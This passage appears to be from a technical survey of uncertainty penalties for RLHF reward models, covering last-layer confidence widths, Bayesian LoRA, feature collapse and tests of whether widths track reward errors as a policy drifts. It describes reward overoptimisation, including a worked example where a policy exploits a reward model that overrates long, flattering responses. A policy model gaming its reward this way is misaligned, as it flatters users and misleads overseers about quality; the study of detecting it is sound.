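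Zhang and colleagues' informal argument is stronger than their theorem. In several studies they cite, retraining only a network's last layer on a small dataset without a misleading correlation made the network rely much less on that correlation. Such results suggest that embeddings often contain the information needed for a correct answer and that the errors come from the last layer. They don't show that the information is always present, or that the confidence width identifies the cases where it is missing. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates.

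### Does the cheaper measure preserve the order?

Last-layer widths are too small, but for a penalty it matters more whether they put responses in the right order. The closest available evidence comes from Ono and colleagues, whose method, SignCert-PO, weights each response by the Euclidean distance the head would have to move to reverse the sign of that response's advantage.

They prove a counterpart of the width inequality. For the advantage Aⱼ of response j, the squared length of the full gradient is

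‖hⱼ − h̄‖² + ‖kⱼ − k̄‖²,

where h̄ and k̄ are the group averages. To first order, the smallest change that reverses the sign is |Aⱼ| divided by the length of the gradient. It is therefore never larger when all the parameters can change than when only the head can. Ono and colleagues point out that this result does not determine whether the two measures rank responses in the same order.

To find out, they generated eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts and scored them with a reward model of 1 billion parameters. Ten times, they added random noise to all of the model's weights, scaled to a tenth of the typical weight in each part of the network, and they recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between this frequency and the head-only measure was 0.72. When they added noise to the model's input embeddings instead, the correlation was 0.67. The correlation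 with whole-model noise stayed stable during policy training.

This correlation is encouraging for SignCert-PO but is much weaker evidence about elliptical widths. A large advantage is hard to reverse whatever the features are, and |Aⱼ| is the numerator of the head-only measure. The two measures could therefore agree even if their denominators were unrelated. For example, suppose the logarithm of |Aⱼ| has a standard deviation of 1, the logarithms of the two gradient lengths each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and all three are independent. The logarithms of the two ratios would still have a correlation of 0.92.

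Ono and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is a real concern. When they grouped responses by their SignCert-PO weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly across the groups, while ‖hⱼ − h̄‖ varied comparatively little. Weighting by the advantage alone gave a somewhat lower win rate, so the distance did contribute. A direct test would compare ‖hⱼ − h̄‖ with the full gradient's length or, better, compare the two elliptical widths on responses from a trained policy. They report neither comparison, and computing full gradients proved infeasible for their larger reward models.

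### Low-rank adapters

A method between the two extremes uses the gradients of a limited set of weights spread through the network. Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product BA. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together have about 66,000 entries, compared with about 17 million in W₀.

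Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to these adapters after ordinary fine-tuning. The earlier section used this approximation for the head alone. Here the variance of a prediction is

gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient with respect to the adapter weights and F is the Fisher information, which plays the role of the weighted sum in the Hessian H. This is a squared elliptical width with adapter gradients as features. The method also chooses λ by maximising an estimate of how probable the training data are under the model, so it needs no validation set. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark from 2026 for Bayesian versions of LoRA, uses the same formula.

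If the trained parameters are the head and the adapters, the earlier proof shows that the exact last-layer width is at most the exact width for the head and adapters together. This inequality can fail if F is approximated. The adapter width need not be smaller than the full-gradient width, because changing an adapter weight by one unit can change the entries of W₀ + BA by more than one unit in total.

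The same group used the method to penalize reward model scores in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a 70-million-parameter reward model to labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each score. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and applied best-of-n sampling.

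Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as n increased. Both penalties improved it considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small n. Combining the penalty with an ensemble of reward models worked better than the ensemble alone. The comparison did not include a penalty from the last layer only, so it did not measure how much the gradients from earlier layers contributed.

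### Memory and time

The main advantage of last-layer features over gradients of the whole network is that they require less memory and computation. The table gives the size of the exact matrix for a language model with 7 billion parameters, at four bytes per entry.

| Features | Number of features | Storage for the matrix | Extra pass through the network for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer embedding | 4,096 | 67 megabytes | none |
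| Rank-8 adapter gradients | about 6 million | about 144 terabytes | backward pass |
| Full gradient | 7 billion | about 200 million terabytes | backward pass |

Even for the adapters alone, F needs further approximation. Yang and colleagues treat each adapter matrix separately and approximate its part of F by a Kronecker product of two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. One of these is 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training, so they store a low-rank approximation of the larger matrix.

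Besides the matrix, the gradients themselves are an obstacle. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of all the responses in a batch, but a width requires a separate gradient for each response. For 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes, and a batch of 64 would take about 900 gigabytes if a program held them all at once. Ono and colleagues ran out of memory quickly even with relatively small reward models. Random projection could compress each gradient to a few hundred numbers, as Tuyls and colleagues do with embeddings. That would solve the storage problem, but each gradient would still need a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as long as the pass that computes the score.

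In the bandit experiments of Xu and colleagues, NeuralUCB took 2.6 to 24 times as long as Neural-LinUCB to run 15,000 rounds, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the largest gap, NeuralUCB took 19,028 seconds and Neural-LinUCB took 783. NeuralUCB was slower even though it used only the diagonal of its matrix.

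## What fails when the features are learned

The confidence bounds in the previous sections assume the features are known in advance, but reward-model training usually adjusts them along with the head. This assumption can fail in four ways: the features may fit noise in the labels, responses of different quality may have the same embedding, the true reward may not be linear in the embedding, and later training may change the features after developers have stored the matrix.

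### Reusing the labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 ratings that are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 independent random features, each with an average square of 1. The developer fits a separate weight to each feature. No feature predicts the ratings, so every true weight is zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. For a feature chosen in advance, the interval of ±1.96 standard errors around the estimate contains zero 95% of the time.

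Now suppose the developer keeps only the feature that fits the ratings best. The largest of the 1,000 estimates typically lies about 3.4 standard errors from zero. If it is positive, the fitted weight is about 0.034 and the interval runs from 0.014 to 0.054. The interval for the best feature's weight contains zero only if all 1,000 estimates lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³. The width can't be used to detect this problem, because for a response with a feature value of 1 it is 0.01 whether the developer chose the feature before or after seeing the ratings.

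A network can search far more thoroughly. If training could mix the 1,000 features in any proportions into one new feature, the best mixture would have a weight about √1,000, or 32, standard errors from zero. A developer who treated this mixture as a single known feature would use a multiplier of 1.96 when the bound needs about 33. Pretraining and short training runs restrict the search in a real reward model, so the shortfall is probably smaller, but no formula gives its size.

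The self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues does not apply to learned features, because it assumes that each embedding hᵢ does not depend on the noise εᵢ in its own rating. Training fits the embeddings to all the labels, noise included, so the sum Σεᵢhᵢ can be much larger than the bound allows.

A developer can fix this by training the network on one half of the comparisons, freezing it, discarding its head, and fitting a new head and a new Λ on the other half. The labels used to fit the new head then have no effect on the features. In the noise example, the chosen feature's weight on fresh ratings would be within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. All pairs from one labeller's ranking have to go into the same half, since they share that labeller's noise.

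Splitting the data between learning the features and fitting the head leaves less for each task. With half the comparisons, widths grow by about 41% wherever the data outweigh λ. For a dataset of 62,000 comparisons and a head with 4,096 weights, the head has fewer than 8 comparisons per weight instead of about 15, and the network also learns its features from half as many labels. Reserving only a tenth of the data for the head would leave the rest for learning the features but make the widths about three times as large. Zhang and colleagues do not split the data.

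### Responses that share an embedding

If two responses have the same embedding, they have the same predicted reward and the same elliptical width, so their confidence bounds are identical for any choice of multiplier. Any other score or measure of uncertainty computed only from the embedding, including the disagreement among an ensemble of heads, is also the same for both.

Near-identical embeddings cause almost the same problem. By the triangle inequality,

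|width(h₁) − width(h₂)| ≤ width(h₁ − h₂) ≤ ‖h₁ − h₂‖/√λ.

With λ = 1, if the embeddings of two responses are 0.05 apart, their confidence widths differ by at most 0.05, no matter how much the responses differ in quality.

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured such distances in reward models. On a standard benchmark of response pairs, the chosen and rejected responses were closest together in the reasoning category, which includes many programming problems. In one pair, both responses are programs meant to return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The correct program checks whether each divisor j is prime, while the wrong one checks n instead and so always returns 1. The programs differ by a single letter, and a reward model trained with the usual loss scored the wrong one higher.

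The usual loss contributes to the problem because its gradient with respect to the head is proportional to the difference between the two embeddings. A close pair therefore produces a weak update even when the model ranks it incorrectly. Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between its embeddings, relative to a running average of that distance. This raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary training had evidently missed some distinctions that were available to the network. However, the method can also amplify noise from pairs of near-duplicate responses when labellers had no real preference between them.

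*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports a root-mean-square difference of between 0.002 and 0.008 between neuron activations on chosen and rejected responses, in reward models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. This shows that largely the same neurons process both responses, but small differences in activation can still produce different rewards if the later weights are large enough.

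### Collapse onto the reward itself

A more extreme kind of collapse occurs in regression. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on robot control, driving and age prediction. Late in training, the last-layer embeddings lay close to a subspace with only as many dimensions as the network had outputs. For a single output, such as a person's age, that subspace is a line in the direction of the head's weight vector.

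A reward model also has a single output. If its embeddings collapsed completely onto the line through w, the elliptical width would contain no information beyond the reward. Let mᵢ be the fitted reward gap in comparison i, and let ρ be the fitted reward of a new response minus that of a reference response. Every embedding difference is then a multiple of w, and the width relative to the reference is

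|ρ| / √(Σᵢmᵢ² + λ‖w‖²).

With 100,000 comparisons, gaps of 1 and a negligible ridge term, a response that scores 3 above the reference has a width of 0.0095. Subtracting 3.9 widths, the largest multiplier that Zhang and colleagues tried, lowers its score by 0.037. The penalty shrinks the margin of every response on the line that scores above the reference by the same 1.2%, so it does not change their order.

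The formula applies only to responses whose embeddings lie on the line. If the embedding of a new kind of response has a component off the line, that component's width is its length divided by √λ, and the penalty can be large. Collapse on the training data is therefore most dangerous when the network also maps unfamiliar responses onto the line.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show that networks can do this. In their two-dimensional illustration, an unconstrained network compresses the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from the training data lands on top of one of the training classes. They also trained image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether uncertainty could distinguish those photographs from pictures of house numbers. One unconstrained model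 classified 93.6% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, but its uncertainty scored 0.498 on the distinction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It is unknown whether reward models collapse this far. Andriopoulos and colleagues used squared error and trained until collapse appeared, whereas reward models start from pretrained networks, learn from comparisons, and often train on each pair only once. Andriopoulos and colleagues found no collapse without weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, but a small amount of weight decay was enough to cause it. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) confirmed that weight decay is necessary and found collapse in several layers below the last one, so taking features from a slightly earlier layer might not avoid it. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found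 that collapsed features typically have fewer degrees of freedom than the targets they should predict.

A developer can test for collapse in a finished reward model by measuring how much of the variation in embedding differences lies along the last-layer weight vector w. If nearly all of it does, the confidence width is mostly a rescaled reward gap.

### Networks that preserve distances

To prevent collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues require the network to preserve distances approximately. For some positive constants c₁ and c₂, any two inputs x and x′ should satisfy

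c₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit stops the network from merging distinct inputs, and the upper limit stops it from separating similar inputs too much. They describe three ways to impose the limits:

- A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to add, but it enforces the limits only loosely and can make training unstable.
- Limiting the size of each layer's weights, in a network whose layers add to their inputs instead of replacing them, is faster and more effective.
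- A reversible network can guarantee both limits, but it uses much more memory and can be hard to train.

The second method raised the score for detecting house numbers from 0.498 to 0.959 in one model and from 0.876 to 0.958 in another, without reducing accuracy. However, the constrained and unconstrained versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint for models that predict several quantities at once.

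The remedy fits language less well than images. The two prime-factor programs are almost identical as text, so a network that preserved textual distance would keep them close together. The constraint would instead have to preserve a distance that reflects quality, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. Language models are also pretrained without such a constraint, and imposing it later could damage the features that make them useful.

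### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Even with fixed features and no collapse, the true reward may not be a linear function of the embedding. Suppose that the best linear approximation has weights w\*, and let ζᵢ be the part of the true reward of training response i that it misses. Assume that no ζᵢ exceeds ε in size. (This ε is a single fixed limit, unlike the random noise terms εᵢ.)

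As in the previous section, the missing parts act like extra noise and add Λ⁻¹Σᵢζᵢhᵢ to the error in the weights. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training embeddings, and ζ the vector of missing parts. In the units of Λ, the squared length of the added error is

ζᵀXΛ⁻¹Xᵀζ.

The nonzero eigenvalues of XΛ⁻¹Xᵀ are mₖ/(mₖ + λ), where mₖ is the amount of data along axis k. All of them are below 1, so the squared length is at most ‖ζ‖², which is at most nε². The confidence radius therefore has to grow by up to

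ε√n.

With ε = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, the increase is about 32. The missing parts can have this effect because they can all push the weights in the same direction, whereas random noise terms largely cancel as data accumulate.

More data may not reduce the resulting error. If unit-length embeddings are spread evenly over d directions, the width is about √(d/n), so the extra margin is up to ε√n × √(d/n) = ε√d, which doesn't depend on the number of examples, n. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the extra margin is up to 6.4, even though every training reward is within 0.1 of a linear function.

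That is the worst case. If w\* is instead the least-squares fit to the true rewards of the training responses, the parts it misses are uncorrelated with the features, and only a small ridge effect remains of the added error. But this w\* may approximate the rewards of other responses much less well, so the error at a new response has the same limit as before.

The linear model can also miss part of a new response's reward, and the training data don't limit how large that part is. Suppose the embedding is one number, the length of the response, and that reward equals length up to 1 and falls by one point per unit after that. All 100,000 training responses have length 1. The linear model fits them perfectly, so ε is zero on the training data. For a response of length 3, it predicts a reward of 3, but the true reward is −1. The width is 0.0095, so the error of 4 is more than 400 widths. With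 only 1,000 training responses, the width would be 0.095, so the additional data make the width ten times smaller but don't reduce the error.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed the same effect in a model that is linear in a finite number of features. They left a gap in the middle of the training inputs. The uncertainty in the gap was large with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as small as in the regions with data.

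### Lower bounds

Better algorithms cannot remove this problem in general. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang constructed tasks in which a linear function of the features approximates the value of every action well, yet the number of attempts any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

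In the same year, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz applied the construction to bandits in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*. They showed that finding an action whose expected reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best can require trying almost every action.

The construction relies on the fact that a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of almost perpendicular vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a million unit vectors can have pairwise inner products of at most about 0.164. Suppose these vectors are the embeddings of a million responses, one with a true reward of 0.6 and the rest with zero. If w is 0.6 times the embedding of the special response, the linear prediction is exactly right for that response and wrong by at most 0.1 for the others. But a learner can't tell from the ratings of ordinary responses which response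 is special, so it has to try about half a million on average to find it.

The same example shows how a penalty can fail if the special response has a reward of −0.6. Suppose a dataset contains every response except that one, and the embeddings are spread evenly. With the noise averaged out, the fitted reward is zero everywhere. The special response has a width of about 0.064, so even a multiplier of 3.9 gives a penalty of only 0.25, less than half the true error of 0.6.

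Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz also proved that a learner who tries a well-chosen set of actions can always find one whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε√d of the best. No method can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. Features are therefore reliable when ε is small compared with 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

### Richer features and other repairs

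Developers could add ε√n to the confidence radius, but they do not know ε, and the resulting margin would often be too wide to use. A richer embedding could reduce ε instead, but a larger head needs more comparisons, and some of the error may come from the labels.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Across a group of labellers, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each result implies a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. But the gaps that a single reward function assigns around a cycle must add up to zero, so it gets at least one of them wrong by log 2 or more, whatever features it uses.

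A coarser embedding can hide the conflict. If the first and third responses share an embedding, the model must give them equal rewards and cannot represent the preference between them. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's loss, beyond what the randomness of the labels makes unavoidable, equals the information lost when the embedding merges responses plus the error from fitting a single reward to the preferences that remain visible. Under a mild condition, lower bounds on these two parts move in opposite directions as the embedding becomes richer. On three datasets of human preferences, an intermediate number of dimensions often gave the lowest loss. Dong and colleagues also prove that training the embedding and the reward together need not reduce either part in a given round, so ordinary training may not find the best balance between the two.

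Another repair replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, in which uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings. Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate the process with a few representative points. On their image task, ten points were enough, and training took only 3% longer than for an ordinary classifier. In the answer-length example, a Gaussian process would correctly flag the answer of length 3. It would also penalise responses that a linear model scores correctly by extrapolation, and it would still fail if the network mapped a bad response to the same embedding as a good one.

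### A matrix from an older network

When developers retrain a reward model on new labels, the embeddings change and the stored matrix goes out of date. This can happen even if no reward changes. In the earlier example with Λ = diag(101, 2), suppose retraining swaps the two entries of every embedding and the two weights of the head. A familiar response moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and its width under the old matrix rises from 0.10 to 0.71. The width of the rare response falls from 0.71 to 0.10, so the penalty now discourages the responses with the most support in the data.

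Rescaling the embeddings also changes the widths. If retraining doubled every embedding and halved the head, the rewards would stay the same, but every width computed with the old matrix would double. Xie and colleagues observed that the scale of embeddings drifts during reward-model training. Their method compensates with a running average, and when they removed it, average benchmark accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of ordinary training.

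The simplest remedy is to recompute Λ after each retraining, as Riquelme and colleagues did in their bandit experiments. This requires keeping all past comparisons and running them through the network again, which takes about a third of the computation of a training epoch on the same data. That is acceptable for occasional retraining, but it is a lot of computation for an update that uses only a few new labels. Recomputing Λ also doesn't fix the reuse of labels, because the new features were again fitted to the labels.

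Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, wanted to avoid storing all past data. Their algorithm keeps 100 examples per action. Before retraining, it records the width sⱼ of each stored example j. After retraining, it looks for a matrix A, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the new embeddings φⱼ the same widths:

φⱼᵀAφⱼ ≈ sⱼ² for every stored example j.

The algorithm then uses A in place of the inverse feature covariance. This technique, called likelihood matching, preserves some information about deleted examples. Without it, errors rose sharply after each retraining because the algorithm started exploring bad actions again.

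Likelihood matching improved the limited-memory version on eight of ten datasets. On a dataset of space-shuttle readings, the total reward with limited memory was 4,825 with matching and 4,623 without it, compared with 4,781 for unlimited memory. But on a dataset of joke ratings, matching reduced the limited-memory total from 11,114 to 9,624, while unlimited memory gave 12,819. *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) later introduced a fully online version that performs about as well as unlimited memory.

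Scaling the 2019 method to a reward model would be hard. The method used embeddings with 50 entries, so the matrix A had 1,275 free entries, and finding it took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop. With 4,096-entry embeddings, A would have about 8.4 million free entries. Even with 50-entry embeddings, 100 stored widths leave most of A undetermined, so the widths of other responses could be wrong.

The method's guarantee also assumes that the true reward is linear in the features both before and after retraining. Zahavy and Mannor concede that this assumption "defeats the purpose of using neural networks", because a developer who already had such features would not need to learn new ones.

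If developers train a reward model once, freeze it, and compute the matrix Λ from the finished network, Λ is not outdated. It becomes outdated if they later collect labels on the policy's new responses and retrain the model.

### Frozen features and variational last layers

Freezing a pretrained network avoids both the reuse of labels and the outdated matrix. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the reward models take the last-layer embedding of the Gemini Nano language model as input, and the training procedure keeps the preference data from changing the language model's weights. The features are known in advance as long as the frozen network was never trained on the labels.

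The drawback is that frozen features can't adapt to the task. A language model forms its embeddings while learning to predict text, so they may barely distinguish correct code from nearly identical wrong code. Developers could instead freeze a network already trained on other preference data. *RewardUQ* found that initialisation strongly affects performance, which makes this option attractive, but developers would have to check that the earlier data did not include the same comparisons.

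Variational last layers train the network together with a normal distribution over the head's weights, so the uncertainty stays up to date as the embeddings change. But the network's other weights are still single estimates fitted to the same labels, so the reported uncertainty does not account for uncertainty in the learned features.

The training objective could even encourage collapse, as Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain for Gaussian processes on learned features. Once the model fits the data well, the main way to improve the objective further is to reduce the log-determinant of the predictions' covariance, and making embeddings collinear does so. For a Bayesian linear head on ratings, that term equals log(det Λ/λᵈ) plus a constant. The same expression appears in the confidence radius of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, so such training can shrink the radius just by discarding distinctions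 between responses.

| Remedy | Label reuse | Shared embeddings | Nonlinear reward | Outdated matrix | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | removed | remains | may get worse | removed | features cannot adapt |
| Separate data for head and features | removed | remains | remains | remains | wider margins, weaker features |
| Distance-preserving network | remains | reduced | remains | remains | needs a meaningful distance between texts |
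| Variational last layer | remains | may get worse | remains | removed | covers only the head |
| Recomputing the matrix | remains | remains | remains | removed | all past data, one more pass |

### The case for relying on pretrained features

Zhang and colleagues argue that pretrained features are good enough, and cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on noisy labels from a weaker model. A new head fitted to correct labels on the fine-tuned model's embeddings still performed well, so the noisy training had not destroyed the useful information.

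This is evidence that a model can learn good features from bad labels. But those experiments trained the new head on correct labels, whereas a reward model learns its head and features from the same noisy comparisons. An embedding can also contain enough information for a good classifier even if no linear function of it approximates the true reward to within 0.016.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer more direct support. They analyse reward models as if the embeddings were fixed. One gradient step on a comparison then changes the reward of a new response with embedding h by an amount proportional to

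hᵀ(h_w − h_l).

With fixed features, training doesn't change the reward of a response whose embedding is perpendicular to every training difference. The width of its confidence bound also stays at the maximum for an embedding of that length, so the width identifies responses whose rewards the data have not influenced.

The analysis predicts that a reward model with a linear head will generalise to rewordings of its training responses, because the reworded responses have similar embeddings to the originals. Razin and colleagues tested this while training all parameters. They trained reward models based on four language models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree. The models ranked every reworded pair correctly. But in a more realistic test on general chat, accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses.

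These results suggest that the main pattern predicted by the fixed-feature analysis still holds when the features change. A valid confidence interval requires much more than this. With 100,000 examples, the ε√n term can be about as large as the multipliers developers use, even when ε is only 0.01. Feature changes too small to affect a ranking experiment could therefore still make the interval invalid.

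Xie and colleagues provide some evidence that the last layer reflects the rest of the network. They compared the distance between paired embeddings with the length of the full gradient of the reward gap. The correlation was 0.93 for the Gemma model, and for the Llama model it rose from 0.68 at the start of reward training to 0.93. But both quantities are ordinary lengths, which depend mainly on the directions where responses vary most. The elliptical width depends most on directions with little data, where the agreement could be much weaker.

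If pretrained features barely moved during training and were already sufficient to predict the reward, developers could freeze them with almost no loss of accuracy and satisfy the bound's assumption of fixed features exactly. If freezing noticeably lowers accuracy, training must change the features in ways that matter to the reward. Comparing the accuracy of a frozen and a fully trained version of the same reward model would therefore show how far the bound can be defended on the grounds that pretrained features barely change.

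A second test would measure label reuse. A developer could train on half of the comparisons, then keep the features fixed and fit a second head on the other half. If the labels had little effect on the features, the two heads' reward gaps would differ by about as much as the weighted widths of the two halves predict. Much larger differences would mean that the features had fit label noise. The second head needs only a logistic regression on stored embeddings, so the test takes little extra compute, and its main drawback is holding comparisons back from training.

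## Whether widths track reward errors as the policy drifts

A penalty can work without a valid confidence bound, as long as it subtracts more from scores that are too high than from accurate ones. Experiments are needed to establish whether the elliptical width does this during policy training, but most researchers have measured something easier.

### The condition a penalty needs

Let e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r\*(x, y) be the signed error of a predicted reward, which is positive when the reward model overrates a response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) expresses the gap between a policy's average predicted reward and its average true reward as the average of e over the policy's responses. Errors on responses the policy never gives therefore do not affect the gap.

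If every response to a prompt had the same width, subtracting it would leave their order unchanged and have no effect on training. What matters is how the width varies among responses to the same prompt. Suppose that a small training step on a score f multiplies the probability of each response by e^(tf) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For each prompt, to leading order,

- the average true reward rises by t × Cov(r\*, f);
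- the policy moves by a KL divergence of t² × Var(f)/2.

The covariance and variance are over the current policy's responses to that prompt. For a fixed KL divergence, the gain in true reward is therefore proportional to the correlation between f and r\*. Now let f = r − b × width. Differentiating the correlation at b = 0 shows that a small penalty increases the gain exactly when

Cov(e, width) > Cov(e, r) × Cov(r, width) / Var(r).

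Roughly, among the current policy's responses to a prompt, those with wider confidence bounds must tend to be more overrated than others with the same predicted reward. The right-hand side of the condition is the covariance that would arise only because width and error both vary with predicted reward. For AdvPO's shared penalty, the condition uses the amount each response is penalized instead of its width.

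The claim that widths predict errors can mean this or either of two weaker things.

| Claim | What researchers compare | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | average width and average error at successive training steps | an alarm, or a rule for when to stop |
| Calibration | intervals and labels on a fixed test set | trusting the intervals on similar data |
| Ranking within prompts | width and signed error among the current policy's responses to one prompt | subtracting the width from the score |

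There are good reasons to expect the trend. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the reward model's average error using its error on the training distribution, amplified by a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution. But a bound on the average can't be used to identify which responses the reward model overrates.

### AdvPO's uncertainty test

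Zhang and colleagues tested the width on a policy in training. Their synthetic set-up used 13-billion-parameter gold models and 7-billion-parameter proxies, with 30% of labels flipped. The proxies ranked 69% of validation pairs correctly for the Anthropic dialogues and 76% for the Reddit summaries. The researchers then ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, logging the policy's responses every 10 steps. They later computed the gold reward, proxy reward and width for each response. For comparison, they measured disagreement in two ensembles, one of three 3-billion-parameter models and one of three 7-billion-parameter models.

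On both datasets, the width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. Disagreement in the smaller ensemble followed the gap less closely, and on the summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Increasing that ensemble to five models did not help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the width signals overoptimisation better than an ensemble of comparable total size does. They plot the relationship but report no correlation coefficient in the text.

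The smaller ensemble was at a disadvantage because the policy was exploiting the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model that was not in that ensemble. Three members also give a poor estimate of variance. For normally distributed rewards, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimate as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71% for five members and 100% for three. Averaging over a batch of responses reduces this noise, but a penalty on individual responses would not have that benefit.

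Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the same embeddings, built from 2,000 random training examples. On the dialogues it behaved much like the width. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed, while the width stayed low. This difference is the experiment's best sign that the width measures more than elapsed training time. But the researchers gave it as their main reason for preferring the width, so the run is not an independent test of that choice.

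### Two curves that rise together

The 150 or so logging points in a run are not independent observations. Width and error both tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, and any two steadily rising curves are highly correlated. The step number and the KL divergence would also correlate strongly with the gap between proxy and gold reward.

The earlier calculation explains why both curves rise. In a small step of training on the predicted reward r, the average of any quantity changes in proportion to its covariance with r. Average width therefore rises if responses with high predicted rewards tend to have wide bounds, and average error rises if they tend to be overrated. Both averages can rise even if width and error are unrelated, or negatively related, among responses with the same predicted reward.

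Suppose a policy gives four kinds of response to a prompt, and the reward model overrates length and flattery. Flattery is common in the reward model's training data, and worked calculations are rare.

| Response | Predicted reward | True reward | Signed error | Width | Predicted reward − width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flattering | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Short, with a calculation | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
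| Long, flattering | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long, with a calculation | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

At first the policy gives all four kinds of response equally often. Training on the predicted reward then raises the share of long responses from 50% to 75% and finally to 100%, split equally between the two long kinds. The average true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while the average width rises from 0.45 to 0.525 to 0.60 and the average error from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.2. The correlation between average width and average error across these steps is exactly 1, so a plot of the run would make the width appear to track the error very well.

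But at the last step, the reward model overrates the response with the larger width less than the other remaining response. A penalty with a coefficient of 1 favours the long, flattering response, which has the lowest true reward of the four. The average true reward would then fall to 0.6, lower than with no penalty. A coefficient above about 3.3 would favour the short, flattering response, with a true reward of 0.8. No positive coefficient favours a response with a calculation, because the flattering response has the smaller width at both lengths.

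At the start of training, the correlation between width and error across the four responses is 0.61, but it is negative within both pairs with equal predicted rewards. Even a positive correlation within a prompt can therefore be misleading if the analysis ignores the predicted reward.

The average width could still be useful as a warning. A developer who stopped training when it began to rise would avoid most of the decline in true reward. A limit on the KL divergence could do the same without requiring the reward model's training data, so the width would have to give an earlier or more reliable warning to be worth computing.

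Zhang and colleagues also report that the width stays stable when AdvPO trains the policy. This shows that AdvPO's penalty on width controls the width, which it would do whether or not widths tracked reward errors.

### RewardUQ: calibration on a fixed test set

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty measures for reward models. It covers four methods, and only the Bayesian linear head is elliptical.

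| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | What training changes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | disagreement among 20 two-layer networks that read the embedding | the heads | 32B |
| Ensemble of adapters | disagreement among 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head | adapters and heads | 4B |
| DPO with dropout | disagreement among 20 versions of the model with random parts of the last layer switched off | the whole language model | 4B |
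| Bayesian linear head | unweighted elliptical width | the linear head | 32B |

The researchers started from two families of models. The Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, had not been trained as reward models. The Skywork reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen 3 models that their developers had already trained on preference data. The researchers tuned each method on the UltraFeedback comparisons, then also trained it on the larger Skywork and Tulu 3 sets. They evaluated everything on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

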